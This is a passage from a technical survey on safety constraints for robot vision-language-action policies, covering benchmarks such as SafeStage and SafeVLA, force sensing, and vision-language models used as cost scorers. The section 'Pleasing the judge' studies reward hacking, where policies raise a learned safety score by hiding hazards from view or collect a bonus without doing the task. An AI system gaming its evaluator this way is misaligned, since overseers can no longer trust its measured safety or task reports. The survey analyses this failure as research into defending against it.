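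### Successful but unsafe

SafeStage tests how often policies finish a task in an unsafe way. Its 97 simulated tasks fall into three groups, according to when a careful robot would have acted differently:

- In 27 tasks the hazard exists before the robot moves anything, as when a bottle rests on the can that the robot must fetch.
- In 40 tasks it arises on the way, as when a stack of cans stands between an apple and its bin.
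- In 30 tasks it concerns how the robot leaves things, as when an orange can roll off its plate.

After each success, the simulation runs for another five seconds with the arm held still, to catch objects that slide or fall late. Luo and colleagues tested four pretrained policies without further training, with 30 rollouts per task. With ordinary instructions, the results were:

| Policy | Success | Safe success | Unsafe success | Share of successes that were unsafe |
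|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano Policy | 52.2% | 15.1% | 37.1% | 71% |
| π0.5 | 41.3% | 11.4% | 29.8% | 72% |
| DreamZero | 30.9% | 10.7% | 20.2% | 65% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 10.6% | 2.2% | 8.4% | 79% |
| Average | 33.7% | 9.8% | 23.9% | 71% |

The safe and unsafe figures for DreamZero are calculated from the averages and the figures for the other three policies. Among successful rollouts, 87 per cent were unsafe when the hazard was present from the start, 51 per cent when it arose during the task, and 84 per cent when it concerned the final state. Counting collisions during the movement would miss many of these cases, because many of the accidents begin when the robot lifts the wrong object first or releases an object in the wrong place.

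These rates do not predict how often a robot would cause harm in an ordinary kitchen, because Luo and colleagues designed every task so that the most direct way of doing it is unsafe. A low violation rate also does not necessarily mean that a policy is safe. GR00T had the lowest rate on the final-state tasks, at 39 per cent, but it completed few tasks and may rarely have put anything down.

The automatic checks agreed well with reviewers who watched videos of 240 rollouts. The reviewers also marked about 96 per cent of the violations that the checks flagged, and the checks flagged about 99 per cent of those that the reviewers marked. Each reviewer judged the rollout against the task's written safety requirement, so the agreement shows that the checks apply the requirement correctly, but not that breaking it would have damaged anything.

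OopsieVerse found a similar gap by measuring damage instead of using hand-written conditions. GR00T N1 completed 73 per cent of attempts on four kitchen tasks but only 18 per cent without damage. It switched on a microwave in 92 per cent of attempts, but only 12 per cent were successful and free of damage. The robot's own arm counts as a damageable object in that task, so a hard push on the button can count as damage even if the microwave is unharmed. The published rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 4 per cent, which fits 25 attempts per task but not the 30 that Balaji and colleagues describe.

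In both benchmarks, about three quarters of successful rollouts were unsafe, but the match may be a coincidence because they used different tasks, versions of GR00T and definitions of safety. On SafeManip's set of 50 kitchen tasks, between 29 and 42 per cent of all rollouts broke at least one rule, depending on the policy. Neither a percentage of "unsafe" behaviour nor a cost budget means much without the definition behind it.

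### Force sensing for fragile objects

A camera can't measure how hard a gripper is squeezing. The acceptable range for an egg is narrow. *VisForce* (Lee and Lim, 2026) used 0.4 newtons per finger as a suitable grip, 0.12 newtons as one that lets the egg slip, and 1.0 newton as one that breaks it. A gripper could crush an egg without exceeding a general limit of 20 newtons, like the one in the mug example.

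VisForce gives π0.5 information about force by drawing an arrow at each fingertip in the wrist camera's image. The length of the arrow shows the force of that finger's motor at that moment. A second image shows how the hand should look and how hard each finger should press. The policy learned from demonstrations at three levels of force, and in 20 attempts it picked up an egg 70 per cent of the time and a tube of toothpaste 80 per cent of the time. Motor force is only an indirect measure of the force on the egg.

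In *ForceVLA2*, Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues (2026) train a policy on 1,000 demonstrations of tasks such as wiping and pressing. The policy outputs both a movement and a contact force for the robot to apply. They report that it succeeded more often than π0 and π0.5 and overloaded the arm less. But it copies the forces that people used, and nothing prevents it from outputting a larger force in a situation that the demonstrations did not cover.

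Like the methods in the earlier sections, *ForceRFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning. It freezes a force-aware VLA and trains a small network to correct each of the VLA's commands, using readings from a wrist sensor that measures three forces and three torques. The network reads the sensor while the robot is executing a chunk, so the robot can respond to contact that began after the VLA planned the movement. On a real robot, this raised success at inserting a plug, fitting a ring on a peg and wiping a whiteboard. However, the reward is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, so the robot gets the same reward whether it forces the plug in or eases it in. The policy therefore learns to use the force readings but has no direct incentive to limit force. The maximum correction size limits how far the network can move a target, but not how hard the robot can press.

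None of these three systems trains a VLA to keep force under an explicit budget. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA set budgets for collision counts and hazard ratings instead. SEVI, the override method from the previous section, treats excessive force as a violation during real-world training, but its task policy is a small network rather than a VLA. A VLA fine-tuned under a force constraint would combine existing parts, and someone may have built one. Choosing the sensor would be harder than choosing the algorithm, because a wrist sensor doesn't detect an elbow leaning on the glass, and its reading includes the weight of whatever the gripper is holding.

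### When the damage comes later than the mistake

If a training rollout ends when the robot lets go of an object, any harm that happens afterward adds no cost. For example, a wine glass left on the edge of a tray might tip over five seconds later. For this reason, SafeStage keeps its simulation running after a success, and training would need a similar wait to count such accidents.

Even when an accident is recorded as a cost, training must still link it to the action that caused it. At SafeStage's rate of 15 actions a second, a glass that falls five seconds after the action responsible falls 75 steps later. With SafeVLA's settings, only about 1 per cent of the cost is assigned directly to an action that far back. Assigning the rest depends on the critic, which would need many examples of glasses that fell and glasses that did not, and would have to distinguish them from a camera image.

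Another solution is to assign the cost when the robot makes the mistake. For the bottle on top of the can, SafeStage records a violation as soon as the robot's movement of the can puts the bottle at risk, even if the bottle has not started to fall. Used as a training cost, this signal would penalize the responsible action with almost no delay. However, someone must specify the support relation for each scene, and the robot would be penalized even when the bottle stays upright.

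SafeManip's rules offer a more general version. Its release rule records a violation if an object has not settled within 100 steps of being let go. Since the software can identify the release, a training algorithm could move the cost back to that step. With a discount of 0.99, moving the cost back 100 steps would make the accident count 2.7 times as much towards the budget, so the designer would have to raise the budget or count costs without a discount. The release may also be the wrong step to assign the cost to. For example, a glass may tip because the robot grasped it at an angle.

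Human takeovers during training can also cause the measured costs to miss dangerous robot actions. In ForceRFT, a person can take over from the robot, and Wang and colleagues do not credit the robot's earlier actions for a success that follows. This is sensible for rewards, since the person may have rescued a bad attempt, but the same rule would do harm if applied to costs. If the robot tilts a glass and it falls after a person takes over, the accident is assigned to the human segment of the rollout, and the robot's action is not penalized. If the person catches the glass in time, there is no accident to record. A cost for the takeover itself would preserve some of this information, although people also take over when a robot is merely slow.

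## Can language and vision-language models supply the costs?

People wrote all the costs in the previous section by hand, down to the breaking load of a wine glass. That works for a benchmark with a known list of objects, but nobody can write rules in advance for every home's kitchen. If a robot spills coffee on a laptop, OopsieVerse can score the damage only because someone entered how much liquid a laptop tolerates. Language models learn from text that is full of warnings about drinks and electronics, so a model might identify the hazard of carrying coffee past an open laptop without anyone having programmed it.

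Researchers have used language and vision-language models to translate written rules into costs, propose hazards to watch for, and score camera images.

### Translating a written rule

Work from 2024 relied on a person to state the rule. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained agents that receive a rule in everyday English, such as a request to stay out of water, but no cost function. A GPT model first condenses the rule to its essential meaning. A second language model turns the result into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. At each step, a program describes the agent's situation in words from fixed templates, and the second model embeds that description too. The predicted cost is

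$$\hat{c}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h_{\text{rule}}, h_{\text{situation}}) > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the cosine measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction and $T$ is a threshold. PPO with an adaptive multiplier then trains on $\hat{c}_t$ as if it were the true cost. The test environments were a grid world with lava, water and grass, and a simulated robot that drives to a goal past several kinds of object.

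In a kitchen, this method would still depend on the person who writes the templates. If no template mentions how far a cup is from a laptop, no rule about that distance can take effect. A description can also resemble a rule even when the robot is obeying it, so similar wording doesn't show a violation. For example, "The cup is well away from the laptop" resembles the rule "keep the cup away from the laptop."

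*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) handles rules about order, such as a ban on touching lava after touching grass. Its network processes the whole sequence of states and actions and produces an embedding at every step. Training pulls the embedding at the moment of violation towards the text of the rule and pushes the earlier ones away from it. A further layer spreads part of the cost over the steps that led up to the violation. The paper reports violation rates up to four times lower than those of agents trained on the true cost function. This is plausible, because the true cost arrived only at the last step, while the learned cost also penalised the steps leading up to it. But each rollout in the training data had to be paired with the rules it broke and end at the step where it broke them, and such data would be hard for someone to provide for a new kitchen.

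### Asking a model what could go wrong

If nobody has written a rule about the laptop, a vision-language model could propose one. Given an image of the table and the robot's instruction, it could list things that must not happen, such as coffee reaching the laptop. A person or another model would then tie each item to measurable quantities, such as the mug's tilt and its distance from the keyboard, and ordinary code would compute the cost at each step. GRAPE, the preference-training method from the first section, does something similar by having a language model write cost functions for each stage of a task.

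The advantage is that the model only has to recognise the hazard, and the cost is then measured geometrically. If the model invents a hazard, for example by banning all movement above the table, the measured cost stays high and the multiplier keeps rising, so the designer will notice. If it overlooks the laptop, the cost is zero and training looks safe. Omissions are more dangerous because the cost curve can't reveal them. A person who checks the list before training has a better chance of finding them.

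### Scoring a frame with a rubric

ShieldVLA's safety critic learns from a margin that a model derives from camera images. Tayal and Nambi ask Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, five fixed questions about a frame. Each answer is a number from 0 to 1, and the prompt describes what several values mean. For the wheeled robot, a proximity score of 0.6 means the obstacle fills a noticeable part of the image, and 1.0 means the robot is about to touch it.

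Take a frame in which a cylinder stands close ahead, near the centre of the image, with one side blocked and the other clear:

| Question | Weight | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity: how close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Heading: is the robot moving towards it? | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Contact: is the robot touching it, or about to? | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Occlusion: is part of it hidden? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
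| Clearance: how little room is left to manoeuvre? | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total | 19 | | 7.8 |

The total, $\rho = 7.8$ out of 19, has no natural zero, so it cannot yet serve as a margin. To find the zero, Tayal and Nambi use one label per rollout, which records whether anything unsafe happened. They copy that label to every frame of the rollout and fit a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \rho) = \sigma(a\rho + b), \qquad \hat{\ell} = -(a\rho + b)$$

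where $\hat{\ell}$ is the margin that the critic receives. With illustrative values of $a = 0.5$ and $b = -3.5$, the frame above has a margin of $-(3.9 - 3.5) = -0.4$ and a 60 per cent probability of being unsafe. If the cylinder were small and off to one side, with scores of 0.3 for proximity and heading and 0 for the rest, the total would be 2.7 and the margin +2.15.

The fit gives safe and unsafe frames equal total weight, so a frame with a margin of zero is equally typical of both groups. About 41 per cent of the wheeled-robot data counted as violations, so a margin of zero there means a real risk of roughly 40 per cent. If only 2 per cent of rollouts were unsafe, it would mean a risk of about 2 per cent, and training would correct the policy in many nearly harmless frames.

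Some of the published prompts fit their tasks poorly. The prompt for the simulated car describes a camera on the vehicle, although the image shows the scene from above. The prompt for SafeVLA's household tasks opens by stating that the simulator has already detected a violation, which invites high scores for harmless frames. It also asks whether the robot hit something it saw earlier, but the scorer gets only the current view.

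Tayal and Nambi let a model propose additions to the rubric. They find pairs of frames that the scores rank in the wrong order, show them to a larger model with 72 billion parameters, and ask for a question that would have told them apart. For the wheeled robot, the proposals with the most votes were how close the robot is to the obstacle's edge (17 of 30) and how far the obstacle overlaps the robot's position (13 of 30). Both largely repeat the rubric's existing questions about proximity and contact. Adding them raised the share of points for nearness from 10 of 19, across two questions, to 19 of 28, across four, even though the instructions asked for criteria that do not overlap. The procedure also starts from labelled rollouts, so it could not identify the risk of spilling something on the laptop until a robot had done so.

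The method is appealing because it takes little compute, but the published timings leave open how the team scored the training steps. Scoring 25,600 frames took 26 minutes on eight GPUs. At that speed, scoring all 12 million training steps would take about 200 hours, but the whole training run took about 8. The team must have scored only a fraction of the steps or reused earlier scores. *ShieldVLA* describes both querying the scorer for each new rollout and finishing the scoring before training.

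### Weak labels and blurred timing

Copying one label to every frame hides when the danger arose. If a robot drives normally for the first 80 steps of a 100-frame rollout and then clips the cylinder, every frame is labeled unsafe, including the first, which may look identical to the first frame of a safe rollout.

This also makes the scores hard to check. Suppose that a fifth of the frames in unsafe rollouts show real danger, and a perfect scorer flags exactly those. Compared with frames from safe rollouts, its ROC-AUC is

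$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

because the other four fifths look no different from safe frames. On SafeVLA's object-finding task, the 8-billion-parameter scorer reached 0.548. Against labels this coarse, that figure is compatible with a good scorer as well as a poor one.

The wheeled robot allows a better test, since the simulator provides true distances. On 160 selected frames, ROC-AUC just before contact was 0.512 with five questions, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and 0.608 with seven, which is only modestly better. A smaller scorer with 2 billion parameters scored 0.500 with five questions, and for any one frame it gave the same answer to all of them. Yet policies trained with the two scorers did about equally well on the robot's task, with 56 per cent success at a cost of 7.59 for the small scorer and 54 per cent at 6.90 for the large one. Both did much better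 than SafeVLA, which had 34 per cent success at a cost of 14.6. So the gain seems to need only a rough overall sense of danger, and there is little evidence that dividing the judgement into five questions helps. Tayal and Nambi argue that a rubric beats a single request to rate safety from 1 to 10, but they report no policy trained with the single request.

Single-frame errors affect ShieldVLA's critic more than they would affect one that averages, because ShieldVLA's backup follows the worst margin ahead. With the wheeled robot's discount of 0.95, one false alarm of −0.4 among frames with a margin of 2 would also make the critic's values negative for the three preceding steps. If 2 per cent of frames gave false alarms independently, 87 per cent of safe 100-step rollouts would contain at least one. Training on many similar frames should smooth out some of these errors, but only if they differ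 from frame to frame.

In simulation, a contact sensor can give the exact time of the violation, so the rubric is needed only to grade the steps leading up to it. On a real robot, a person watching the video could mark the first dangerous frame, which would take a few seconds per failed rollout. Dong and colleagues learn how to divide the cost among earlier steps, but they also start from a known moment of violation.

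### Rubric scores against plain collision signals

If a simulator can detect collisions, the rubric has to improve on that signal to be worth using. Tayal and Nambi replaced the rubric margin with a value of +1 in safe frames and −5 in collisions, and kept the critic and the gate on the task reward. Success means reaching the goal without any violation:

| Task | Collision signal: success / cost | Rubric: success / cost |
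|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 31% / 2.80 | 54% / 6.90 |
| Finding an object | 65% / 1.60 | 68% / 1.44 |
| Fetching an object | 60% / 7.14 | 49% / 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 25% / 1.20 | 45% / 3.50 |

*ShieldVLA* says the collision signal made task performance collapse on three of the four tasks. The table supports this only for the wheeled robot and the arm, where policies trained on the collision signal also had less than half the cost of those trained on the rubric. For fetching, policies trained on the collision signal completed more tasks safely. Policies trained on the rubric did better on both measures only for finding an object, and the margin was close to the variation between training runs.

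Tayal and Nambi explain the low success rates by saying that a binary signal carries no information away from the collision, so the gate fires too early. The choice of −5 may explain much of it. For a policy heading for a collision, the backup gives the state $k$ steps before contact a value of

$$1 - 6 \times 0.95^{k}$$

which stays below the gate's threshold of 0.1 for the last 36 steps. That is 3.6 seconds, in which the wheeled robot can cover 3.6 metres of an arena only 6.4 metres wide. Much of the arena would then lie in the zone where training ignores the task. With −1 in place of −5, the warning would come 15 steps ahead. The experiment therefore shows that the rubric beat one particular collision signal on safe success, and a signal with a smaller penalty, or one based on distance, might have closed the gap.

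### Frozen image-text scores in simulated driving

CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI, takes less compute to use as a scorer than Qwen. It embeds images and sentences in the same space, so that an image lies close to sentences that describe it. Researchers call such scores frozen because the model needs no further training. Three 2026 papers by Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming of Iowa State University tested CLIP as a safety signal, and their conclusions changed considerably between June and October.

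In June, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, compared each camera frame of a simulated racing car with four captions about good driving and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The similarity to the good captions earned a reward bonus. The similarity to the danger captions, averaged over all the driving between two updates, went into the multiplier:

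$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta_1 (J_C - d) + \eta_2 (\bar{c}_{\text{CLIP}} - \tau)$$

The ordinary term responds only after collisions. The extra term was meant to raise the penalty earlier, because in a plotted rollout the danger score climbed several steps before the car touched a barrier. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic, the method also cut the share of episodes that exceeded four times the cost budget from 41 to 26 per cent on the medium setting.

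Tetteh and Fleming's *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) re-examined the method in September with more training runs and longer tests. The benefit appeared in a different place:

| MetaDrive setting | Catastrophes in June's tests: without / with CLIP | Catastrophes in September's tests: without / with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% / 35% | 14.0% / 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% / 26% | 26.0% / 28.0% |
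| Hard | 33% / 31% | 31.6% / 19.4% |

The September result on the hard setting came from ten runs per method, and the 95 per cent interval for the fall was 3 to 22 points. But two sets of runs with the same settings differed by 7 to 8 points, so a 12-point change is not far above the noise. Some of the improvement may also come from driving less. With CLIP, 28.6 per cent of episodes on the hard setting had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2 per cent without it. The test roads were also not new, because the simulator chooses a road by dividing the scenario number by the size of the training pool and taking the remainder. Test scenario 10,007, for example, was training scenario 7.

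The multiplier term had almost no effect. It never exceeded 0.005, while the typical gap between cost and budget was 15.2. Removing it and replaying the logged updates changed the multiplier by at most 0.00036. A larger weight would not have fixed the design, because averaging over a batch of episodes discards the order of events. Even a perfect collision predictor, averaged this way, would only tighten or loosen the budget.

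Tetteh and Fleming tested directly for advance warning by checking whether any CLIP score was higher in the 1 to 40 steps before the racing car hit a barrier. All 96 ROC-AUC values were below 0.5, so the scores, including the danger score, were lower before contact. The test covered only the racing car, not the MetaDrive traffic where the gain occurred.

A signal that reliably falls before a crash could still be useful, and in October Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, investigated why it falls. They used policies that had never received the score, so no policy could have adapted to it, and compared the steps before 130 separate contacts with contact-free moments in the same episodes. They looked at the method's confidence weight,

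$$\kappa = \big|\,2\,\sigma(100\,m) - 1\,\big|$$

where $m$ is the average similarity to the good captions minus the average similarity to the danger captions. It began to fall about 20 steps before contact, and the fall remained when they matched moments with the same distance and direction to the nearest hazard.

Their further tests point away from hazard detection:

- The fall was large when hazards were far away (1.37 standard deviations) and too small to establish when they were near (0.34).
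- Rewriting the four good captions as negations barely changed the result, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed it.
- A score based only on what all eight captions have in common kept 73 per cent of the effect.
- The effect appeared from the driver's viewpoint but not reliably from a chase camera or from above.

All eight captions describe a car, mostly on a track. The simplest explanation is that the score measures how much the image looks like that scene. A car that has drifted off its line has a less typical view and is also more likely to crash, whether or not a barrier is visible. The results also depend heavily on the encoder. In the audited version of CLIP, the good captions were as similar to the danger captions as they were to one another. A larger version separated them better, and its danger score rose before contact, but nobody has yet tested whether that score responds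 to the hazard itself.

The October paper also retrained policies on MetaDrive's hard setting. Catastrophes occurred in 28.1 per cent of episodes without CLIP and 19.2 per cent with it. The rate was 17.6 per cent when a constant of 0.85 replaced the frame-by-frame confidence, and 21.0 per cent when the confidence values were replayed from a different episode. A lower catastrophe rate alone is therefore no evidence that the confidence weight reflects danger in the current frame. However, the tests were too small to show that these versions are equivalent, and the constant still scaled a bonus that used CLIP's similarity to the good captions.

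### From the racetrack to the tabletop

The driving results don't refute ShieldVLA. CLIP compares an image with a sentence, while ShieldVLA's scorer answers specific questions. A calibration step and a critic then process the answers. The driving policies were also small networks that acted on numerical readings, not VLAs. Some contact is part of an arm's job, so a scorer would have to tell acceptable contact from unsafe contact in images that share nearly every object. Captions that differ only in which object the gripper touches would probably lie very close in CLIP's embedding space, so a CLIP score may work less well for manipulation than for driving.

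The camera's position also matters. With a fixed camera above the table, the scene looks much the same before and after the arm starts to tip a glass, so its resemblance to "a tidy kitchen table" would barely change. A wrist camera moves with the arm, as the driver's view moves with the car. But in other simulated tasks, the October audit found that the most informative viewpoint changed with the environment, so a designer cannot assume that a view that worked for one robot will work for the next.

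The same audit is easy to apply here. A team can run the scorer on rollouts from policies that never trained on it, compare its scores on frames just before a collision and on matched frames from safe moments, and train one policy on scores replayed from other rollouts. ShieldVLA includes none of these checks. Its closest equivalent is a comparison in which a small scorer did nearly as well as a large one, and that result is a reason to run all three.

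### Pleasing the judge

Training a policy on a model's scores rewards behavior that the model scores as safe, whether or not it is safe. In the rubric example, suppose the robot turns until the cylinder is out of view. Proximity, heading, contact and clearance all drop to 0, the total falls from 7.8 to at most 2, and the margin rises from −0.4 to at least +2.5, although the robot is no further from the cylinder. Turning away does make the wheeled robot in this benchmark safer, because it can't reverse, but the household robot in SafeVLA's tasks can reverse and could back into something it no longer sees.

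The racing experiments show that a policy can earn a high return from the scorer's bonus without doing the task. In June, one version of the method logged a return of about 64, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary constrained baseline, and appeared to drive well while staying within a cost limit. The bonus was 0.1 times the score at each step, so an average score of 0.64 over 1,000 steps adds 64 by itself. In September, Tetteh and Fleming separated the bonus from the track reward and found that a version with a logged return of 31.8 earned only 0.06 from the track. In 1,000 test episodes, no policy completed any of the seven stages. Almost any view of the track earned the bonus, so the policies could collect it without fooling the scorer.

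The best safeguard is to evaluate the policy with a measure it was not trained to satisfy. Tayal and Nambi compute the costs in their results from simulated distances and contacts, so a policy that merely looked safe to the scorer would not have lowered them. ShieldVLA also trains a critic on the scores and never uses them as reward, so the policy cannot raise its reward just by scoring well. But ShieldVLA's calibration uses rollouts from the starting policy, and as the policy changes it may reach views where the same scores mean something else. Refitting the regression on recent rollouts takes under a minute, but it is harder to determine which of those rollouts were unsafe without using the same scorer.

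### Force in an image

None of these image scores measures force, so they cannot distinguish a safe grip on a wine glass from one that is about to break it. A camera can show the broken glass afterwards, but the critic can learn to predict the break from such images only if its training data contains many similar breakages. ShieldVLA's contact question is whether the robot is touching something, and its tasks mostly count any such contact as a failure, so the limitation hardly shows in its results.

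One option is to add force to the scorer's input, for example by giving it wrist images with force arrows like those VisForce gives to π0.5. Dong and colleagues' network takes numerical states and actions, so it could take force readings directly. The other option is to have a language model propose which objects are fragile and how much force each can take, and have a sensor check that the robot stays within those limits. A person would still need to test the limits. If the model proposes 5 newtons per finger for an egg, the robot can stay within its budget while pressing five times as hard as the 1 newton that broke the egg in VisForce's tests.

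## How much task success do safety constraints cost?

A constraint can only remove options, whether people or models supply the costs, so the best policy within a cost budget can never earn more reward than the best policy without one. Yet SafeVLA and SafeDojo both report higher task success with a constraint than without. Either the unconstrained training must have fallen short of the highest possible reward, or the measured difference must be due to chance.

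### The trade-off curve

Let $J^*(d)$ be the highest average reward that any policy can reach within a budget $d$:

$$J^*(d) = \max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Plotted against $d$, this is the trade-off curve. It never falls as the budget grows, because a looser budget only adds policies to choose from. In the mug example, reaching straight across scores −80 with three units of cost, and the detour scores −100 with none:

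| Budget | Best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always take the detour | −100 |
| 0.3 | Reach straight across in one rollout out of ten | −98 |
| 1.5 | Reach straight across in half of all rollouts | −90 |
| 3 or more | Always reach straight across | −80 |

Between budgets of 0 and 3, each extra unit of budget raises the reward by about 6.7. That slope is the Lagrange multiplier at which the two routes scored equally, so the multiplier measures how much reward is lost for each unit the budget is tightened. Above a budget of 3, the curve is flat and the multiplier is zero.

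Both routes deliver the mug, so the safety constraint here adds 20 steps without lowering the success rate. That rate would fall only if the safe route were less reliable, for example because the arm ran out of time or had to hold the mug at an awkward angle.

The curve can also be flat from the start. If the glass touches the mug, the direct reach pushes the mug away and the arm needs 30 more steps to recover it. The direct reach then scores −110, so the detour is the best policy under every budget. A policy trained only on the task could still miss the detour, and adding a safety cost might help it find that path.

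### A robot that does nothing has no cost

A robot that never moves satisfies every safety budget, so a low safety cost means little without a success rate. *SafeDojo* came close to this case in an ablation without the reward for task progress. The policy succeeded in 3 per cent of rollouts and used 298 steps on average, close to the limit. Standing still is sometimes right, however. When Zhang and colleagues gave SafeVLA's policy impossible tasks, it often stopped moving.

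Reporting success and cost side by side is better but still leaves a gap, because two averages do not reveal which rollouts had the violations. If a share $S$ of rollouts succeed and a share $V$ contain a violation, the safe success rate can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\, S - V) \;\le\; \text{safe success} \;\le\; \min(S,\, 1 - V)$$

If a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of rollouts and violates a safety constraint in 20 per cent, its rate of success without a violation could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent. It is 80 per cent if all the violations happen in failed rollouts, and 60 per cent if they all happen in successful ones.

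An average cost gives an even wider range for safe success, because it doesn't show how many rollouts had violations. On SafeVLA's picking-up task, success was 92.8 per cent and the average cost was 0.37. At most 37 per cent of rollouts can have had a violation, so safe success was at least about 56 per cent. On the other two tasks, the average cost was above 1, so every rollout could have had a violation, and the calculation gives no useful lower limit.

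### SafeVLA against task-only training

Zhang and colleagues compared SafeVLA mainly with FLaRe, a 2024 method that fine-tunes robot policies on the task reward alone. They evaluated both methods themselves. Both started from the same imitation policy, and FLaRe trained for at least as many steps as SafeVLA. They also trained a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty weight of 1 and two versions of SafeVLA that update the multiplier differently, one with the PID rule and one with an augmented Lagrangian. Each table cell gives the success rate and then the average cumulative cost.

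| Method | Finding | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| Task reward only (FLaRe) | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |
| SafeVLA, augmented Lagrangian | 84.9% / 3.3 | 92.8% / 1.7 | 67.3% / 8.0 |
| SafeVLA, PID rule | 85.9% / 1.6 | 86.2% / 2.3 | 63.5% / 8.3 |

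SafeVLA's headline result is an 83.58 per cent reduction in cost, which matches the fall in the sum of the three task costs from 62.8 to 10.3. Fetching accounts for 35.3 of that 52.5-unit reduction, or two thirds, so the headline figure mostly reflects one task. The reductions on the separate tasks were 85, 95 and 81 per cent. Their plain average is 87 per cent, so summing the costs does not exaggerate the improvement.

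In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues divided the same costs into robot cost, for collisions that could damage the robot, and object cost, for disturbing objects. Robot cost made up about 94 per cent of FLaRe's total. SafeVLA reduced robot cost from 59.0 to 9.9 over the three tasks and object cost from 3.8 to 0.4. Most of the absolute reduction therefore comes from the robot bumping into fewer things as it moves around, which is only weak evidence that it handles objects more carefully.

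The fetching column also shows that task training can increase harm. FLaRe raised success from 14 to 60.5 per cent but tripled the cost. Dividing cost by success gives the number of violations per completed task, which is about 100 for the imitation policy, 72 for FLaRe and 13 for SafeVLA. By this measure FLaRe improved slightly on the imitation policy, which rarely finished, even though FLaRe averaged more violations per rollout.

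SafeVLA also reports a success rate 3.85 per cent higher than FLaRe's in relative terms. The average rise is 3.0 percentage points, or roughly 17 more successes in 543 test tasks. If the test rollouts are independent, the result is consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 8. This rules out a large loss at this budget but does not establish a gain. The range also leaves out variation between training runs, which could be larger than the variation between rollouts.

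### Fixed weights and other budgets

The fixed penalty did worse than SafeVLA on both success and cost in all three tasks. Its success rate was 7 points lower than FLaRe's on finding and 16 points lower on fetching, and its cost was still more than twice SafeVLA's on both. On picking up, it did not reduce cost. The same penalty weight therefore had very different effects on the three tasks, although they share a robot, a simulator and a definition of cost.

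This does not prove that fixed penalties are worse in general, since a weight of 1 may have been a poor choice. But when Zhang and colleagues tried a range of weights, none that met SafeVLA's cost limit did as well as the adaptive one. In theory, some fixed weight should support the same policy, so the adaptive rule's advantage probably comes from how training proceeds. SafeVLA's multiplier starts near zero and changes as the policy improves, while a fixed weight stays the same throughout training. A finer search of weights, or a schedule that raises the weight over time, might narrow the gap.

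The team also varied the budget, setting it at 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the task-only policy's cost. On the finding task, these budgets allow about 1.2, 2.3 and 5.8 violations per rollout. Varying the budget is the right way to trace the trade-off between safety and task success, but even the tightest budget allows more than one violation per rollout. A household robot would need to operate much closer to zero violations. Getting there means removing the last risky shortcuts, and task success could fall much faster as the budget tightens.

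Success and cost can change with the multiplier rule even when the budget stays the same. On the pickup task, the PID version's success was 6.6 points lower than ordinary SafeVLA's, and its cost was six times as high. A team that had tried only the PID rule might have concluded that safety constraints make the robot worse at picking things up. On the fetch task, the augmented version did slightly better than ordinary SafeVLA on both measures.

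### Is cost decoupled from success?

Zhang and colleagues claim that SafeVLA largely decouples safety from task performance. They base this on a correlation of −0.18 between safety cost and task success, with a p-value of 0.014, slightly above their 1 per cent significance threshold.

With about 190 rollouts, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation between cost and success runs from about −0.31 to −0.04, so there is probably a weak link. Rollouts with higher cost were more likely to fail, which is the opposite of what a trade-off between safety and success would produce. Rollout length could explain this. A robot that can't find its target keeps moving until the 600-step limit, which gives it more chances to collide.

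The correlation between safety violations and task success within one policy can't measure the trade-off between policies. Suppose that policy A always touches the glass three times and delivers the mug in 90 per cent of rollouts, while policy B never touches the glass and delivers the mug in 70 per cent. The number of touches never varies within either policy, so it can't correlate with success, yet switching from A to B lowers success by 20 points. A policy can also have a strong negative correlation because its crashes always ruin the task, even though making it safer wouldn't reduce its success.

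The correlation between cost and success may be weaker for SafeVLA than for the task-only policy (−0.39) partly because SafeVLA's costs are lower. When most rollouts have a cost near zero, there is little variation in cost to correlate with success. The comparison of SafeVLA's success rate with FLaRe's is much better evidence that the safety constraints reduced task success only slightly, if at all, in these tasks.

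### SafeDojo's comparison on SafeLIBERO

SafeDojo makes a broader comparison and measures safe success directly. It uses Level I of SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which an obstacle stands close to the object the arm must move. There are 16 tasks in four suites, and the published rates are consistent with 50 rollouts per task. SafeDojo's team ran every method themselves, including SafeVLA, so the baselines are their own versions of other groups' methods. All methods started from the same policy, which the team had fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations.

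The table gives average results over all 16 tasks. SafeDojo reports success, safe success and the share of rollouts without a collision. The last three columns are calculated from those figures, and rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Method | Success | Safe success | Success with a collision | Failure without a collision | Failure with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 23.0% |
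| AEGIS (action filter) | 32.4% | 28.5% | 3.9% | 53.0% | 14.6% |
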